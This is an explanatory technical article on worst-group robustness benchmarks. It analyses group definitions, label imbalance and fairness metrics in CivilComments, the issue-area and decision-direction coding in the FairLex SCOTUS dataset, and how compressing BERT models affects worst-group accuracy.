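This puts every comment in exactly one of four groups. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) calls this the coarse version and lists the number of training comments in each group. The totals and percentages are calculated from these counts.

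| Label | No identity mentioned | Identity mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | 148,186 | 90,337 | 238,523 |
| Toxic | 12,731 | 17,784 | 30,515 |
| All comments | 160,917 | 108,121 | 269,038 |
| Share toxic | 7.9% | 16.4% | 11.3% |

Their example of a toxic comment with an identity is "Democrats, RINO's and atheists won't be happy until they have destroyed conservatives and christians." (RINO means "Republican in name only".) The comment mentions Christians, but as the supposed victims of the people it attacks. Their example of a toxic comment without an identity attacks bureaucrats and lawyers in Oregon.

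In CivilComments, a comment is about twice as likely to be toxic if it mentions an identity, but the correlation is much weaker than the 76% in MultiNLI. Most comments about each of the eight identities are not toxic, so someone who knew only that a comment mentioned an identity should still guess "not toxic".

An identity mention can still change a close decision. In the training data, the odds of toxicity are $17{,}784 / 90{,}337 \approx 0.197$ for comments that mention an identity and $12{,}731 / 148{,}186 \approx 0.086$ for those that don't, so a mention multiplies the odds by about 2.3. Suppose a comment without a mention has a 35% chance of being toxic, or odds of 0.54, judging by its other content. If the classifier treats a mention as independent evidence, adding one raises the odds to 1.23, a probability of 55%, and the classifier labels the comment toxic. It could flag a heated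 but harmless comment about Muslims for this reason, though it would not flag a friendly one.

Identity mentions are sometimes relevant, however. The comment about a book by a woman is toxic because of what it implies about women, and removing its last three words removes the insult. In the terms Joshi and colleagues used for negation, the mention is sometimes necessary for the label but never sufficient. An ideal classifier should therefore notice identities without treating a mention alone as evidence of toxicity.

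### Scores under the two groupings are not comparable

Papers report "worst-group accuracy on CivilComments" under either grouping, and the difference is easy to miss. *Just Train Twice* uses the sixteen groups, while Izmailov and colleagues use the four. Gee and colleagues also use the any-mention attribute and cite *WILDS* for it, although the main metric in *WILDS* uses sixteen groups.

Pooling the identities usually raises the score, because a group with low accuracy is averaged with groups that have higher accuracy. One model in *WILDS* was trained to keep its losses on toxic and non-toxic comments balanced. Its lowest average accuracy in any of the sixteen groups was 69.2%, on toxic comments that mention Christians. Weighting its accuracies on toxic comments by group size gives about 75% for all eight identities together. This only approximates the four-group figure, because it counts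 a comment once for every identity it mentions, but it suggests that the same predictions would score several points higher under the four groups.

The worst-group score could also be lower with four groups than with sixteen, because only the four include toxic comments that mention no identity. A classifier that relies on identity mentions to recognise toxicity should miss these comments more often than other toxic comments.

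*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists the two versions as separate datasets. The four-group version has the usual 269,038 training and 133,782 test comments, and the eight-identity version has 148,304 and 71,854. The second test figure equals the sum of the sixteen test groups in *WILDS*, so the eight-identity version appears to leave out comments without an identity and repeat a comment once for each identity it mentions. If so, even average accuracy measures something different in the two versions. Judging by the training figures, comments that mention any of the eight identities mention about 1.4 of them on average ($148{,}304 / 108{,}121$).

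*WILDS* also provides a field that combines all the identities in the original data, including mental illness. Four groups built from this field would differ slightly from four built from the eight identities.

### A classifier that always answers "not toxic"

Toxic comments are rare enough that a classifier can get a very low worst-group score without using identities. We can compare two simple rules on the four-group training counts. One always answers "not toxic", and the other answers "toxic" exactly when a comment mentions an identity.

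| Group | Always "not toxic" | "Toxic" if an identity is mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Not toxic, no identity | 100% | 100% |
| Not toxic, identity | 100% | 0% |
| Toxic, no identity | 0% | 0% |
| Toxic, identity | 0% | 100% |
| Average accuracy | 88.7% | 61.7% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 0% |

Both rules have a worst-group accuracy of 0%, even though the first ignores the cue and the second uses only the cue. The first has the higher average accuracy. Both still have a worst-group accuracy of 0% with sixteen groups.

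A trained classifier is much better than either rule, but the rarity of toxic comments affects it too. Harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by almost eight to one, so standard training favors predicting "not toxic" in uncertain cases. The standard-trained model in *WILDS* was less accurate on toxic comments than on harmless ones. It correctly classified 57.4% of toxic comments that mention other religions, close to its worst-group accuracy of 56.0%.

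This is the reverse of the error that first worried researchers. A model that treated identity mentions as evidence of toxicity should catch toxic comments more easily when they mention an identity. When Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, without using the identity annotations, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2%. Much of the original gap therefore seems to come from label imbalance.

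### Flagging harmless comments and missing toxic ones

A classifier can harm a group of people in two ways. It can flag harmless comments about them as toxic, which makes it harder for anyone, including members of the group, to discuss the group. It can also miss toxic comments about them, which leaves abuse in place. Worst-group accuracy reflects whichever error is more frequent in the worst group, but the score alone doesn't show which error that is.

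*WILDS* gives both accuracies for the model trained with losses balanced across the two labels. The identities below are ordered by the share of test comments mentioning them that are labeled toxic, from lowest to highest.

| Identity mentioned | Share toxic | Accuracy on harmless comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 9.4% | 92.6% | 69.2% |
| Female | 13.8% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
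| Other religions | 14.9% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Male | 15.4% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Muslim | 23.3% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| LGBTQ | 27.5% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| White | 28.2% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| Black | 31.5% | 72.2% | 79.6% |

The model's accuracy on harmless comments falls almost steadily as the toxic share of comments mentioning an identity rises. It flags 7.4% of harmless comments that mention Christians and 27.8% of those that mention Black people. Its accuracy on toxic comments tends to rise with the toxic share. We would expect roughly this pattern from a model that has learned how often comments mentioning each identity are toxic and uses those rates in its predictions.

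This pattern doesn't prove that the model is responding to the identity itself. Harmless comments about race may be angrier on average than harmless comments about Christianity, and so harder to tell from toxic ones. The model also flags harmless comments about White people almost as often as those about Black people, so the pattern isn't limited to minorities. The model may instead be responding to the vocabulary of arguments about race.

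All these accuracies depend on the threshold chosen for the classifier's score, above which a comment counts as toxic. With a higher threshold, the classifier flags fewer harmless comments but misses more toxic ones, so worst-group accuracy can change without any change to the model.

Borkan and colleagues wanted metrics that don't depend on the threshold and that keep the two errors apart. They started from the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two kinds perfectly, and 0.5 is what random scores would achieve. Let $D_g^-$ and $D_g^+$ be the harmless and toxic comments that mention identity $g$, and let $D^-$ and $D^+$ be the harmless and toxic comments in the rest of the data, which they call the background. Their three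 metrics are

$$\text{Subgroup AUC} = \text{AUC}(D_g^- + D_g^+)$$
$$\text{BPSN AUC} = \text{AUC}(D^+ + D_g^-)$$
$$\text{BNSP AUC} = \text{AUC}(D^- + D_g^+)$$

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", where "positive" means toxic. A low BPSN AUC means that harmless comments about the identity often score higher than toxic comments about other things, so the classifier will flag harmless comments at many thresholds. BNSP stands for "background negative, subgroup positive". A low BNSP AUC means that toxic comments about the identity often score lower than harmless comments about other things, so the classifier will miss toxic comments at many thresholds.

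Suppose a classifier scores every harmless background comment 0.1 and every toxic one 0.6, but scores harmless comments about gay people 0.7 and toxic ones 0.9. Its subgroup AUC is 1, because among comments about gay people, every toxic one scores higher than every harmless one. Its BNSP AUC is also 1. But its BPSN AUC is 0, because every harmless comment about gay people scores higher than every toxic background comment. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore flag every harmless comment about gay people. Raising it to 0.8 would prevent this, but the classifier would then miss every toxic background comment.

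The first version of Perspective had a milder form of this fault. Borkan and colleagues tested it on 77,000 simple sentences, half of them toxic, built from templates with 50 identity terms. For "homosexual", the subgroup AUC was 0.98 and the BNSP AUC was 1.0, but the BPSN AUC was only 0.43, meaning that a harmless sentence with "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. For "gay", the BPSN AUC was 0.57. The later version raised the BPSN AUC to 0.91 for "homosexual" and 0.84 for "gay".

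AUCs change only when the ranking of harmless and toxic comments changes, so they can miss a smaller shift in the scores. Borkan and colleagues therefore added a second kind of metric, the average equality gap, which compares comments with the same label. For toxic comments, with $s(x)$ as the classifier's score,

$$\text{Positive AEG} = \frac{1}{2} - P\big(s(x) > s(x_g)\big), \qquad x \in D^+, \ x_g \in D_g^+$$

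The negative AEG does the same for harmless comments. Both range from −0.5 to 0.5. They are zero when neither set tends to score higher, and positive when comments about the identity do. In the template test of the first version, "black" had a BPSN AUC of 0.99 but a negative AEG of 0.26. This means a harmless sentence with "black" outscored a harmless background sentence about 76% of the time, but rarely outscored a toxic one. Such a shift would do little harm if a website uses a single well-placed threshold, but it could matter if moderators review comments in order of their scores.

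On the human-rated comments, both versions of Perspective tended to give harmless comments about identities toxicity scores that were too high. The bias was strongest for Black, homosexual and Jewish identities, and weakest for male, Christian and Asian ones.

A public competition on the dataset, hosted by the data-science site Kaggle, ranked entries by a weighted combination of such metrics. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues replaced this combination with worst-group accuracy, partly for simplicity. They also argue that subgroup AUC can mislead because it assumes that a classifier could use a different threshold for each identity. That objection is fair for subgroup AUC, as the invented classifier shows, but BPSN and BNSP AUC were designed to detect this problem. Worst-group accuracy also has drawbacks, since it gives both kinds of error equal importance and ties the result to one threshold.

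### Whose judgement the labels record

Toxicity is partly a matter of opinion, and a vote among ten raters is only a rough measure of what most people think. Suppose 40% of all potential raters would call a comment toxic, so the majority would consider it harmless. If ten of them judge it independently, there is about a 37% chance that at least five call it toxic and it gets the wrong label. At 30%, the chance is still 15%. A classifier that predicted majority opinion perfectly would therefore be marked wrong on some borderline comments.

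This affects worst-group accuracy if borderline comments are more common in some groups than in others. *WILDS* suggests that raters may disagree more about comments that mention some identities, which could explain part of the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. Training a separate model on each identity's comments might show how accurate a model can be on them, but some identities have too few comments for that. For example, comments that mention Black people make up less than 4% of the training data.

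Goyal and colleagues selected 25,500 comments from the Civil Comments archive, a third labeled as mentioning African Americans, a third labeled as mentioning LGBTQ people, and a third with neither label. Three pools of American raters judged every comment. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. Each pool gave each comment five ratings on a scale from −2 (very toxic) to 1 (not toxic).

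The African American pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one full point on about 12% of comments, and the LGBTQ pool's did so on almost the same share. Some of these differences must be due to chance, since two random sets of five raters would also sometimes differ. But 71% of these comments mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of those on which the pools agreed exactly. Raters thus seem to disagree more about comments that mention identities, which the benchmark uses to define its groups.

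The effect on yes-or-no labels is probably smaller than the 12% suggests. Even among the comments with large differences, the control pool rated only 7.2% as toxic on average and the African American pool 4.5%. Most of these differences must therefore be between "not toxic" and "unsure", which would not change a label.

The rater pools called comments toxic at nearly the same rate. The odds of a toxic rating were about 4% higher in the LGBTQ pool than in the control pool, and the African American and control pools did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Compared with the control pool, the other two rated some comments as more toxic and others as less toxic. Replacing the raters would therefore change which comments count as toxic but leave the share of toxic comments about the same, so the dataset's averages would not reveal the change.

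The differences were larger for some kinds of toxicity. The odds of seeing a threat in a comment were about 40% higher for African American raters than for control raters, and about 22% higher for LGBTQ raters. Both pools were somewhat more likely than the control pool to see an attack on someone's identity, but African American raters were slightly less likely to see an insult. Members of a group may recognise hostility that outsiders overlook and accept language that outsiders take for abuse.

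Unlike newer datasets, CivilComments has no separate set of labels from members of the group a comment is about. *ModelCitizens* (2025), for example, has 6,822 posts about eight identity groups, rated by both members of the group in question and outsiders. Many of the posts also come with a conversation written by a language model, so that raters can judge them in context. Researchers can use such data to check whether a classifier that seems to flag harmless comments about a group is wrong by that group's standards or only by outsiders' standards.

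## The Supreme Court corpus: issue areas and the direction of decisions

The third dataset, SCOTUS, consists of United States Supreme Court opinions, many of them thousands of words long. The model has to identify the issue area of each case.

### Opinions joined to a database

Chalkidis and colleagues built the dataset for *FairLex* by matching the text of each opinion with its entry in the Supreme Court Database. The political scientist Harold Spaeth created this database, which records sixty variables for each case, such as the parties, the issue and the outcome. The opinion is the model's input, and the issue area in the database is the label.

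Chalkidis and colleagues sorted the 9,262 opinions by date and split them into 7,417 for training (1946–1982), 914 for development (1982–1991) and 931 for testing (1991–2016). A model therefore has to classify later cases than the ones it learned from, as it would in practice.

The year ranges in *FairLex* are doubtful, though. *LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021) gives exactly the same ranges for an earlier version of the task, but with 5,000, 1,400 and 1,400 opinions. If both descriptions were right, *FairLex* would have 2,417 more opinions than *LexGLUE* from the first period but 486 fewer from the second and 469 fewer from the third. It seems more likely that *FairLex* changed the proportions of the split but kept the old dates. In *LexGLUE*, 82% of the opinions come before the 1991 cut, so the *FairLex* training set, which has the first 80% of opinions, should run to about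 1990, and its test set probably starts well after 1991.

### How an opinion gets its issue area

Coders for the Supreme Court Database first give each case an issue, such as "search and seizure, vehicles" or "desegregation, schools". There are 278 issues, each belonging to one of 14 issue areas. According to the database, coders go by the subject matter of the dispute rather than its legal basis, so they would choose "sex discrimination" over "the equal protection clause". They rely on the court's own statements about what the case concerns.

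The borders between issue areas are partly conventional. Criminal Procedure covers the rights of people accused of crimes, but the due process rights of prisoners fall under Due Process. A case about the meaning of a criminal tax law counts as Criminal Procedure, not Federal Taxation. Disputes over the government taking private property count as Due Process, although the documentation suggests some users may prefer to move them to Economic Activity. Spaeth writes in *Online Codebook* that when a case involved women or Native Americans, he gave priority to the issues concerning them.

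A classifier can't infer all these conventions from general knowledge of the law, so it has to learn them from the training data. Where examples are scarce, it may give a sensible answer that the benchmark counts as wrong. The Supreme Court Database describes its areas as "both over- and under-specified", especially Criminal Procedure, Civil Rights and Economic Activity. These three areas account for 59% of the training opinions.

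The number of labels in the task differs between sources. The *FairLex* paper gives 14. The *Dataset Card for "FairLex"*, the description posted with the data on Hugging Face, gives 14 in some places and 11 in another. The code that Chalkidis and colleagues released with the data lists 11, leaving out Interstate Relations, Miscellaneous and Private Action.

Eleven is almost certainly right, since Gee and colleagues' published group counts also cover 11 areas and add up to all 9,262 opinions. The omissions also make sense. The database never labels interstate or private-law cases liberal or conservative, so they could not be used in a comparison by direction. Private-law issues also occur only in cases older than the dataset. Miscellaneous is a small category for cases that fit nowhere else.

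### Respondent type and decision direction

*FairLex* has two attributes for SCOTUS. One is the type of respondent, the party that answers the appeal. Chalkidis and colleagues equate respondents with defendants, but the two can be different parties. In *Miranda v. Arizona*, Ernesto Miranda was the defendant at trial, and the respondent was the state that had convicted him. The database has 311 values for respondent type, which Chalkidis and colleagues sorted by hand into five categories: person, public entity, organisation, facility and other.

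An opinion's heading usually names the respondent. The sample record on the dataset card begins with "MICHIGAN NAT. BANK v. MICHIGAN(1961)", and its respondent is a public entity. A model could therefore use the heading to infer the respondent type and learn, for example, that cases against a state often concern criminal procedure.

(The same record shows a trap in the documentation. Its label is 9, and the case is about a state's power to tax shares in national banks. If we count from zero, as the code does, 9 means Federalism, which fits. The list of areas on the card starts from one, which would make the case Judicial Power. Anyone who decodes the labels with the card's list will get the wrong area every time.)

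The other attribute is the direction of the decision, which the database codes as conservative, liberal or unspecifiable. SCOTUS uses only the first two values.

Chalkidis and colleagues chose these attributes to study fairness, which they define as similar performance across groups. They don't argue that direction is a spurious cue. They describe three kinds of attribute that matter for fairness in law: the characteristics of the parties, the region and the legal topic. Respondent type is a characteristic of the parties, but direction doesn't clearly belong to any of the three kinds. Gee and colleagues later made direction a test of subgroup robustness, alongside negation words and identity mentions, by combining it with the issue area.

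### Unequal scores that three explanations fail to account for

BERT can normally process at most 512 word pieces, which is too few for most opinions. Chalkidis and colleagues therefore used a hierarchical model that can process up to 4,096. A small BERT-like network turns each paragraph into its own vector. A second network with two layers then adjusts each vector based on the others, and the model combines them into a single vector for the whole opinion, from which it predicts the issue area. The researchers trained the model five times with ERM and averaged the scores.

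| Group | Training opinions | Change in labels, training to test | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal decision | 3,335 | 0.04 | 76.2 |
| Conservative decision | 3,146 | 0.05 | 80.8 |
| Respondent: person | 1,847 | 0.05 | 74.9 |
| Respondent: public entity | 2,796 | 0.07 | 77.4 |
| Respondent: facility | 140 | 0.26 | 80.7 |
| Respondent: organisation | 741 | 0.11 | 81.1 |

The model scores 4.6 points lower on liberal decisions than on conservative ones, and 6.2 points lower when the respondent is a person than when it is an organisation. These gaps are modest compared with others in *FairLex*. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights, a similar model scored 21.5 points lower for one group of defendant states than for the other.

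Chalkidis and colleagues tested three possible explanations for such gaps. The simplest is that the model was trained on too few examples of the group with the lower score. This doesn't explain the gap between liberal and conservative decisions, because liberal decisions score lower but are slightly more common. It doesn't explain the gaps between types of respondent either, since facilities have almost the highest score with only 140 training opinions.

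Another possibility is that the mix of issue areas within a group changed between the training years and the test years. The third column of the table gives the size of this change, where zero means no change. (The main text of *FairLex* calls the measure Kullback–Leibler divergence, but an appendix gives the same figures as Jensen–Shannon divergence.) The change is about equal for liberal and conservative decisions. Among respondents, it is largest for facilities, which again score well.

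Their last explanation is that some groups contain more cases from the label that the model finds hardest. They measured this as

$$\text{WCI} = \frac{\text{test cases with the worst label}}{\text{all test cases in the group}}$$

where WCI stands for worst-class influence. A footnote in *FairLex* counts decision direction among the attributes for which this influence goes with more errors. However, the paper's own figures point the other way, at 0.08 for liberal decisions and 0.17 for conservative ones, which have the higher score. There is also little reason to expect WCI to explain a gap in macro-F1, because macro-F1 weights all labels equally.

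None of the three explains either gap on SCOTUS. The group with the fewest training cases had the lowest score for only four of the ten attributes in the four *FairLex* datasets. Chalkidis and colleagues also tried training methods designed to protect the weakest group, but these did not reliably help.

Two inconsistencies make the exact scores less certain. First, the training counts for direction add up to 6,481, not 7,417, and so do the counts for respondent type when the 957 opinions in "other" are included. Missing directions can't explain the difference, because Gee and colleagues found a direction for all 7,417 opinions. The counts may come from an earlier split, since 6,481 is almost exactly 70% of 9,262.

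Second, another table in *FairLex* gives the lowest group score for the same kind of model as 76.6 for direction and 70.8 for respondent type, compared with 76.2 and 74.9 above. Averaging could explain the lower score for respondent type. If a different group does worst in each run, the average of the five lowest scores will be below the lowest of the groups' average scores. But averaging can't explain the higher score for direction, because the average of the lowest scores can never be above the lowest average. The two tables therefore probably describe different sets of runs, and the gap between liberal and conservative decisions may be somewhat smaller or larger than 4.6 points.

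### Why direction is unlike a negation word

Anyone can check whether a hypothesis contains "never". To find the direction of a decision, a coder has to know what the dispute was about, who won, and which side counts as liberal in disputes of that kind. The Supreme Court Database's *Decision Direction* sets out different rules for different issue areas. In simplified form, the main ones are:

| Issue area | A liberal decision generally favours |
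|---|---|
| Criminal Procedure | The person accused or convicted |
| Civil Rights, First Amendment | The person claiming a right |
| Due Process | The party opposing the government, except in most disputes over taking property |
| Unions, Economic Activity | Unions, consumers, competitors and government against business |
| Judicial Power | The use of power by the courts |
| Federalism | The federal government against the states |
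| Federal Taxation | The United States against the taxpayer |

A win for the federal government is therefore conservative in a criminal case but liberal in a tax case. A single decision can also be both. In a 1974 case, the court found that a health inspector had not violated the Fourth Amendment by entering a company's land without a warrant to check for smoke pollution. The decision is conservative on search and seizure but liberal on natural resources, which the database lists as a second issue.

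The winning party does not always determine a decision's direction. If the majority reverses a conviction and orders a new trial, while the dissenting justices would have reversed it outright, the Supreme Court Database's coding rules classify the decision as conservative. Although the accused won, the majority gave them less than the dissent would have.

The attribute and the label also come from the same code. Ignoring complications such as dissents, we can write

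$$\text{label} = \text{area}(\text{issue}), \qquad \text{attribute} = d(\text{issue}, \text{outcome})$$

where $d$ stands for the rules above. A negation word is a tempting shortcut because a model can detect it without understanding how the two sentences relate. Direction offers no such shortcut, since a model would normally have to work out the issue before it could tell whether a decision was liberal. By then it would already have the answer to the task.

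A model might still use other clues to a decision's direction, such as the name of the justice who wrote the opinion, but these would not help it much. Criminal Procedure is the most common issue area in the training data, and a model that always predicted it would be right 21.2% of the time. A model given the true direction of every decision and nothing else would do best by predicting Criminal Procedure for conservative decisions and Economic Activity for liberal ones. It would be right 24.2% of the time, only 3 percentage points more.

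A low score on liberal privacy cases, for example, is therefore weak evidence that the model relied on direction. It does show that the model is bad at these cases, which matters to anyone who wants to use it on them. Reliance on a cue is more plausible for respondent type, because the text includes the respondent's name, which by itself gives some information about the subject.

### Disputes over the database's coding

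Scholars of the court have criticised both variables that define the groups in SCOTUS. Harvey and Woodruff (2013), in *Confirmation Bias in the United States Supreme Court Judicial Database*, asked whether coders' expectations about a court had influenced how they coded its decisions. In a sample of comparable cases, the issue code depended partly on who won and on the justices' known political preferences, as confirmation bias would predict. A decision by a liberal court was more likely to get an issue code that led to the decision being classified as liberal.

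Many cases fit more than one issue, so a coder could apply the rules for direction perfectly and still introduce bias through the choice of issue. Good Authority, a political science site, discusses *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969), which concerned a joint operating agreement between two newspapers. A coder could treat it as a First Amendment case or as an antitrust case. A ruling for the newspapers would be liberal under the first code, because it favours the press, and conservative under the second, because it favours business over competition.

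Political scientists worry mainly that this exaggerates how much the justices' ideology affects their decisions, and Harvey and Woodruff found that it does. For a classifier, the problem is that one debatable coding choice changes both the label and the attribute. If a coder moves the newspaper case from First Amendment to Economic Activity, a model that answers "First Amendment" is now wrong, and its error counts against a group with a different issue area and the opposite direction. In MultiNLI, a wrong label leaves the attribute correct, because the attribute depends only on whether the hypothesis contains one of the four words. Harvey and Woodruff's result doesn't show how many of the 9,262 opinions have this problem.

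In *Coding Complexity*, Shapiro (2009) objected to the issue codes. Shapiro recoded a random sample of recent cases and found that the database omits significant information about law and legal doctrine, particularly doctrine about the courts and the structure of government. This is partly because the database describes a case's policy context, generally with only one issue, while an opinion often deals with several legal questions.

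This objection matters less for SCOTUS than for research on how the justices use the law. The task is only to identify the general subject, so a classifier that learns the database's policy categories is doing what the task requires. But the limit to one issue does matter, because an opinion may spend many pages on whether the court has the power to hear a dispute and then settle a question about unions, and only one of the two answers counts as correct in the benchmark. This probably happens most with Judicial Power, since almost any kind of case can raise a question about the courts' authority.

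Spaeth describes possible errors in the database as "actual or debatable" and invites users to redefine any variable in their own copies. Chalkidis and colleagues caution that the correct answers in their other three datasets depend on how judges interpret the law, but they exempt SCOTUS. This is perhaps too confident. Although the SCOTUS labels don't depend on a judge's ruling in the same way, they depend on the coder's reading of the case.

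### Twenty-two groups

Gee and colleagues combined the 11 issue areas with the two directions to form 22 groups. Their published table gives the size of each group, but some of its names appear to be wrong. The last area is Interstate Relations in the table, with the liberal count first, but Federal Taxation in the released code, with conservative first.

Under the database's rules, interstate cases never have a direction, so they can't form a liberal group and a conservative group. Gee and colleagues may have taken the first 11 names from the list of 14, where Interstate Relations is 11th and Federal Taxation is 12th.

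The group sizes strongly suggest that the directions are swapped as well. The groups that Gee and colleagues call liberal hold 48.5% of the training opinions (3,595), while in *FairLex* 48.5% of decisions are conservative. The tax cases also suggest a swap. A tax decision is liberal if it favors the United States, which tends to do well before the Supreme Court. Yet only 67 of the 276 tax decisions in the training data would be liberal under the published names, compared with 209 if the directions are swapped.

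The table below therefore uses the names from the code. The last column is calculated from the training counts.

| Issue area | Training, conservative | Training, liberal | Test, conservative | Test, liberal | Liberal share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal Procedure | 869 | 701 | 114 | 101 | 45% |
| Civil Rights | 536 | 683 | 72 | 90 | 56% |
| First Amendment | 267 | 334 | 37 | 39 | 56% |
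| Due Process | 130 | 162 | 23 | 24 | 55% |
| Privacy | 66 | 29 | 6 | 3 | 31% |
| Attorneys | 34 | 32 | 4 | 6 | 48% |
| Unions | 149 | 174 | 20 | 28 | 54% |
| Economic Activity | 644 | 925 | 70 | 112 | 59% |
| Judicial Power | 689 | 384 | 75 | 39 | 36% |
| Federalism | 144 | 189 | 13 | 22 | 57% |
| Federal Taxation | 67 | 209 | 4 | 29 | 76% |
| All areas | 3,595 | 3,822 | 438 | 493 | 52% |

The wrong names don't affect worst-group accuracy, because each group still contains the same opinions, but they would mislead someone who wanted to know which kind of decision a model handles badly. For example, the published table lists the smallest group as conservative privacy decisions, but the group seems to consist of liberal ones.

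The two directions are fairly evenly balanced in most areas, so the small groups are small mainly because their areas are rare. Privacy has 95 training opinions and Attorneys has 66, compared with 1,570 for Criminal Procedure. In MultiNLI, by contrast, the small groups result from the attribute rather than from rare labels. A model with a low worst-group score on SCOTUS may have had too few training examples from a rare area, whatever the direction of the decision.

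### What three test opinions can show

Liberal privacy decisions have only three opinions in the test set. A model's accuracy in this group can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Suppose that its true accuracy, meaning the share it would get right in an unlimited supply of similar cases, is 80%. The chance that it gets at most one of the three right is

$$P(K \le 1) = 0.2^3 + 3 \times 0.8 \times 0.2^2 = 0.008 + 0.096 = 0.104$$

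where $K$ is the number of correct answers. About one time in ten, then, a model that is right 80% of the time will score 33% or less. The opposite mistake is also possible. A model with a true accuracy of only 37% has a 5% chance of getting all three right.

The standard error of a measured accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At $p = 0.8$, this is 23 percentage points for the SCOTUS group of three opinions and 1.3 points for MultiNLI's smallest group, which has 886 test pairs. One wrong answer lowers accuracy by 33 points in the SCOTUS group and by 0.1 points in the MultiNLI group.

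Worst-group accuracy makes this worse because it picks out the lowest of 22 scores, and the groups most likely to have an unusually low score by chance are the smallest. Five groups have six or fewer test opinions. Suppose again that a model's true accuracy is 80% in every group, so that there is no real gap at all. The probability that a group scores 50% or lower by chance is 10.4% with three opinions, 18.1% with four and 9.9% with six. There is one group of three, two of four and two of six, so if errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the five scores 50% or lower is

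$$1 - (0.896)(0.819)^2(0.901)^2 \approx 0.51$$

A perfectly even model would therefore have a worst-group accuracy of 50% or less about half the time.

Gee and colleagues trained a model several times and averaged the results, which reduces the variation that comes from training. This doesn't solve the problem, because every run is tested on the same three opinions. If two of them are unusual, or if a coder assigned them to a debatable issue area, the score will be low in every run.

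Macro-F1 has a similar weakness, even though *FairLex* uses larger groups. The liberal score covers 493 test decisions, but it is an average of F1 over 11 issue areas, so privacy counts for one eleventh of it with only three liberal opinions. A model that finds all three and never predicts privacy wrongly has an F1 of 1 for that label. Missing two of them lowers that F1 to 0.5, which lowers macro-F1 by 0.5/11, or about 4.5 points. The whole gap between liberal and conservative decisions was 4.6 points. Other areas may well have contributed to it, but two difficult opinions could produce a gap of almost that size.

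At 80% accuracy, a group needs 64 test opinions for a standard error of 5 percentage points. Only seven of the 22 groups have that many, all in Criminal Procedure, Civil Rights, Economic Activity or Judicial Power. Accuracy in these seven groups can be compared with some confidence. For the smallest groups, the number of correct answers, such as "one of three", would be more informative than a percentage.

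## One experiment on all three datasets: compressed BERT models

Running a large classifier on millions of texts is expensive, so companies often compress it, which means making it smaller or faster while trying to keep its accuracy. Earlier studies of image classifiers had found that compression can preserve overall accuracy while reducing accuracy on rare kinds of images. Gee and colleagues tested whether the same happens with text by comparing BERT-Base, the 109-million-parameter version of BERT, with 18 altered versions on MultiNLI, CivilComments and SCOTUS.

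### Four ways to compress BERT

Knowledge distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher". In the *TinyBERT* method (Jiao, Yin and colleagues, 2019), the student learns to reproduce both the teacher's answers and its internal values, such as the attention matrices that control how much each word piece draws on the others. Gee and colleagues used seven small models that they class as distilled: BERT-Medium, Small, Mini and Tiny, DistilBERT, and two versions of TinyBERT with six and four layers. The smallest, BERT-Tiny, has 4 million parameters.

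Pruning removes parts of a network that seem to matter little. BERT-Base has 144 attention heads, the units that compute the attention matrices. Gee and colleagues removed the 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of heads with the smallest weights. Even with 80% of the heads removed, the model has 87 million parameters, because most of BERT's weights are outside the attention heads.

Quantisation stores weights less precisely, here as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers. Dynamic and static quantisation both round the weights after fine-tuning, and both also round the values that pass between layers. Dynamic quantisation sets the range for these values separately for each input, while static quantisation fixes it in advance from training examples. Quantisation-aware training imitates the rounding during fine-tuning, so the weights can adapt to it.

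Vocabulary transfer replaces BERT's general list of word pieces with one fitted to the dataset. A legal vocabulary, for example, might store "certiorari" as a single piece. Gee and colleagues tried vocabularies of 100%, 75%, 50% and 25% of the original size. The 100% version doesn't make the model smaller, so only 17 of the 18 settings compress the model.

They fine-tuned each model five times with standard training, starting from different random points, and averaged the results. They used the groups only to evaluate the models. The CivilComments results use the four groups, and the SCOTUS results use the 22 groups defined by issue area and direction.

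The experiment also used only the first 512 word pieces of each court opinion, whereas the hierarchical model in *FairLex* could read 4,096. BERT-Base still identified the issue area correctly in 82.6% of test cases, so the opening of an opinion usually seems to be enough. But a model may fail on some cases just because the main issue comes up after the cutoff.

### Lower worst-group scores on two datasets

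The table gives average and worst-group accuracy for BERT-Base and eleven of the altered versions.

| Model | Size (MB) | MultiNLI average | MultiNLI worst | CivilComments average | CivilComments worst | SCOTUS average | SCOTUS worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 438 | 82.58 | 64.06 | 92.96 | 52.22 | 82.62 | 50.36 |
| BERT-Medium | 166 | 79.02 | 55.46 | 92.70 | 55.02 | 80.50 | 38.18 |
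| BERT-Small | 115 | 75.86 | 47.40 | 92.70 | 55.44 | 79.06 | 40.76 |
| BERT-Tiny | 18 | 64.90 | 19.26 | 92.04 | 54.26 | 63.02 | 0.00 |
| DistilBERT | 268 | 80.14 | 58.40 | 92.90 | 50.42 | 81.02 | 46.40 |
| TinyBERT, 6 layers | 268 | 85.26 | 72.74 | 92.80 | 52.72 | 77.58 | 29.78 |
| 20% of heads pruned | 416 | 82.08 | 61.24 | 92.80 | 56.64 | 81.84 | 44.00 |
| 80% of heads pruned | 347 | 78.78 | 52.64 | 92.76 | 52.94 | 79.94 | 33.30 |
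| Dynamic quantisation | 181 | 76.74 | 58.48 | 92.48 | 36.96 | 72.44 | 3.34 |
| Static quantisation | 183 | 77.98 | 57.64 | 92.40 | 35.16 | 75.30 | 16.36 |
| Quantisation-aware training | 183 | 79.44 | 57.26 | 92.50 | 60.24 | 80.20 | 43.20 |
| Vocabulary at 25% | 368 | 81.26 | 63.92 | 92.90 | 52.14 | 81.42 | 40.44 |

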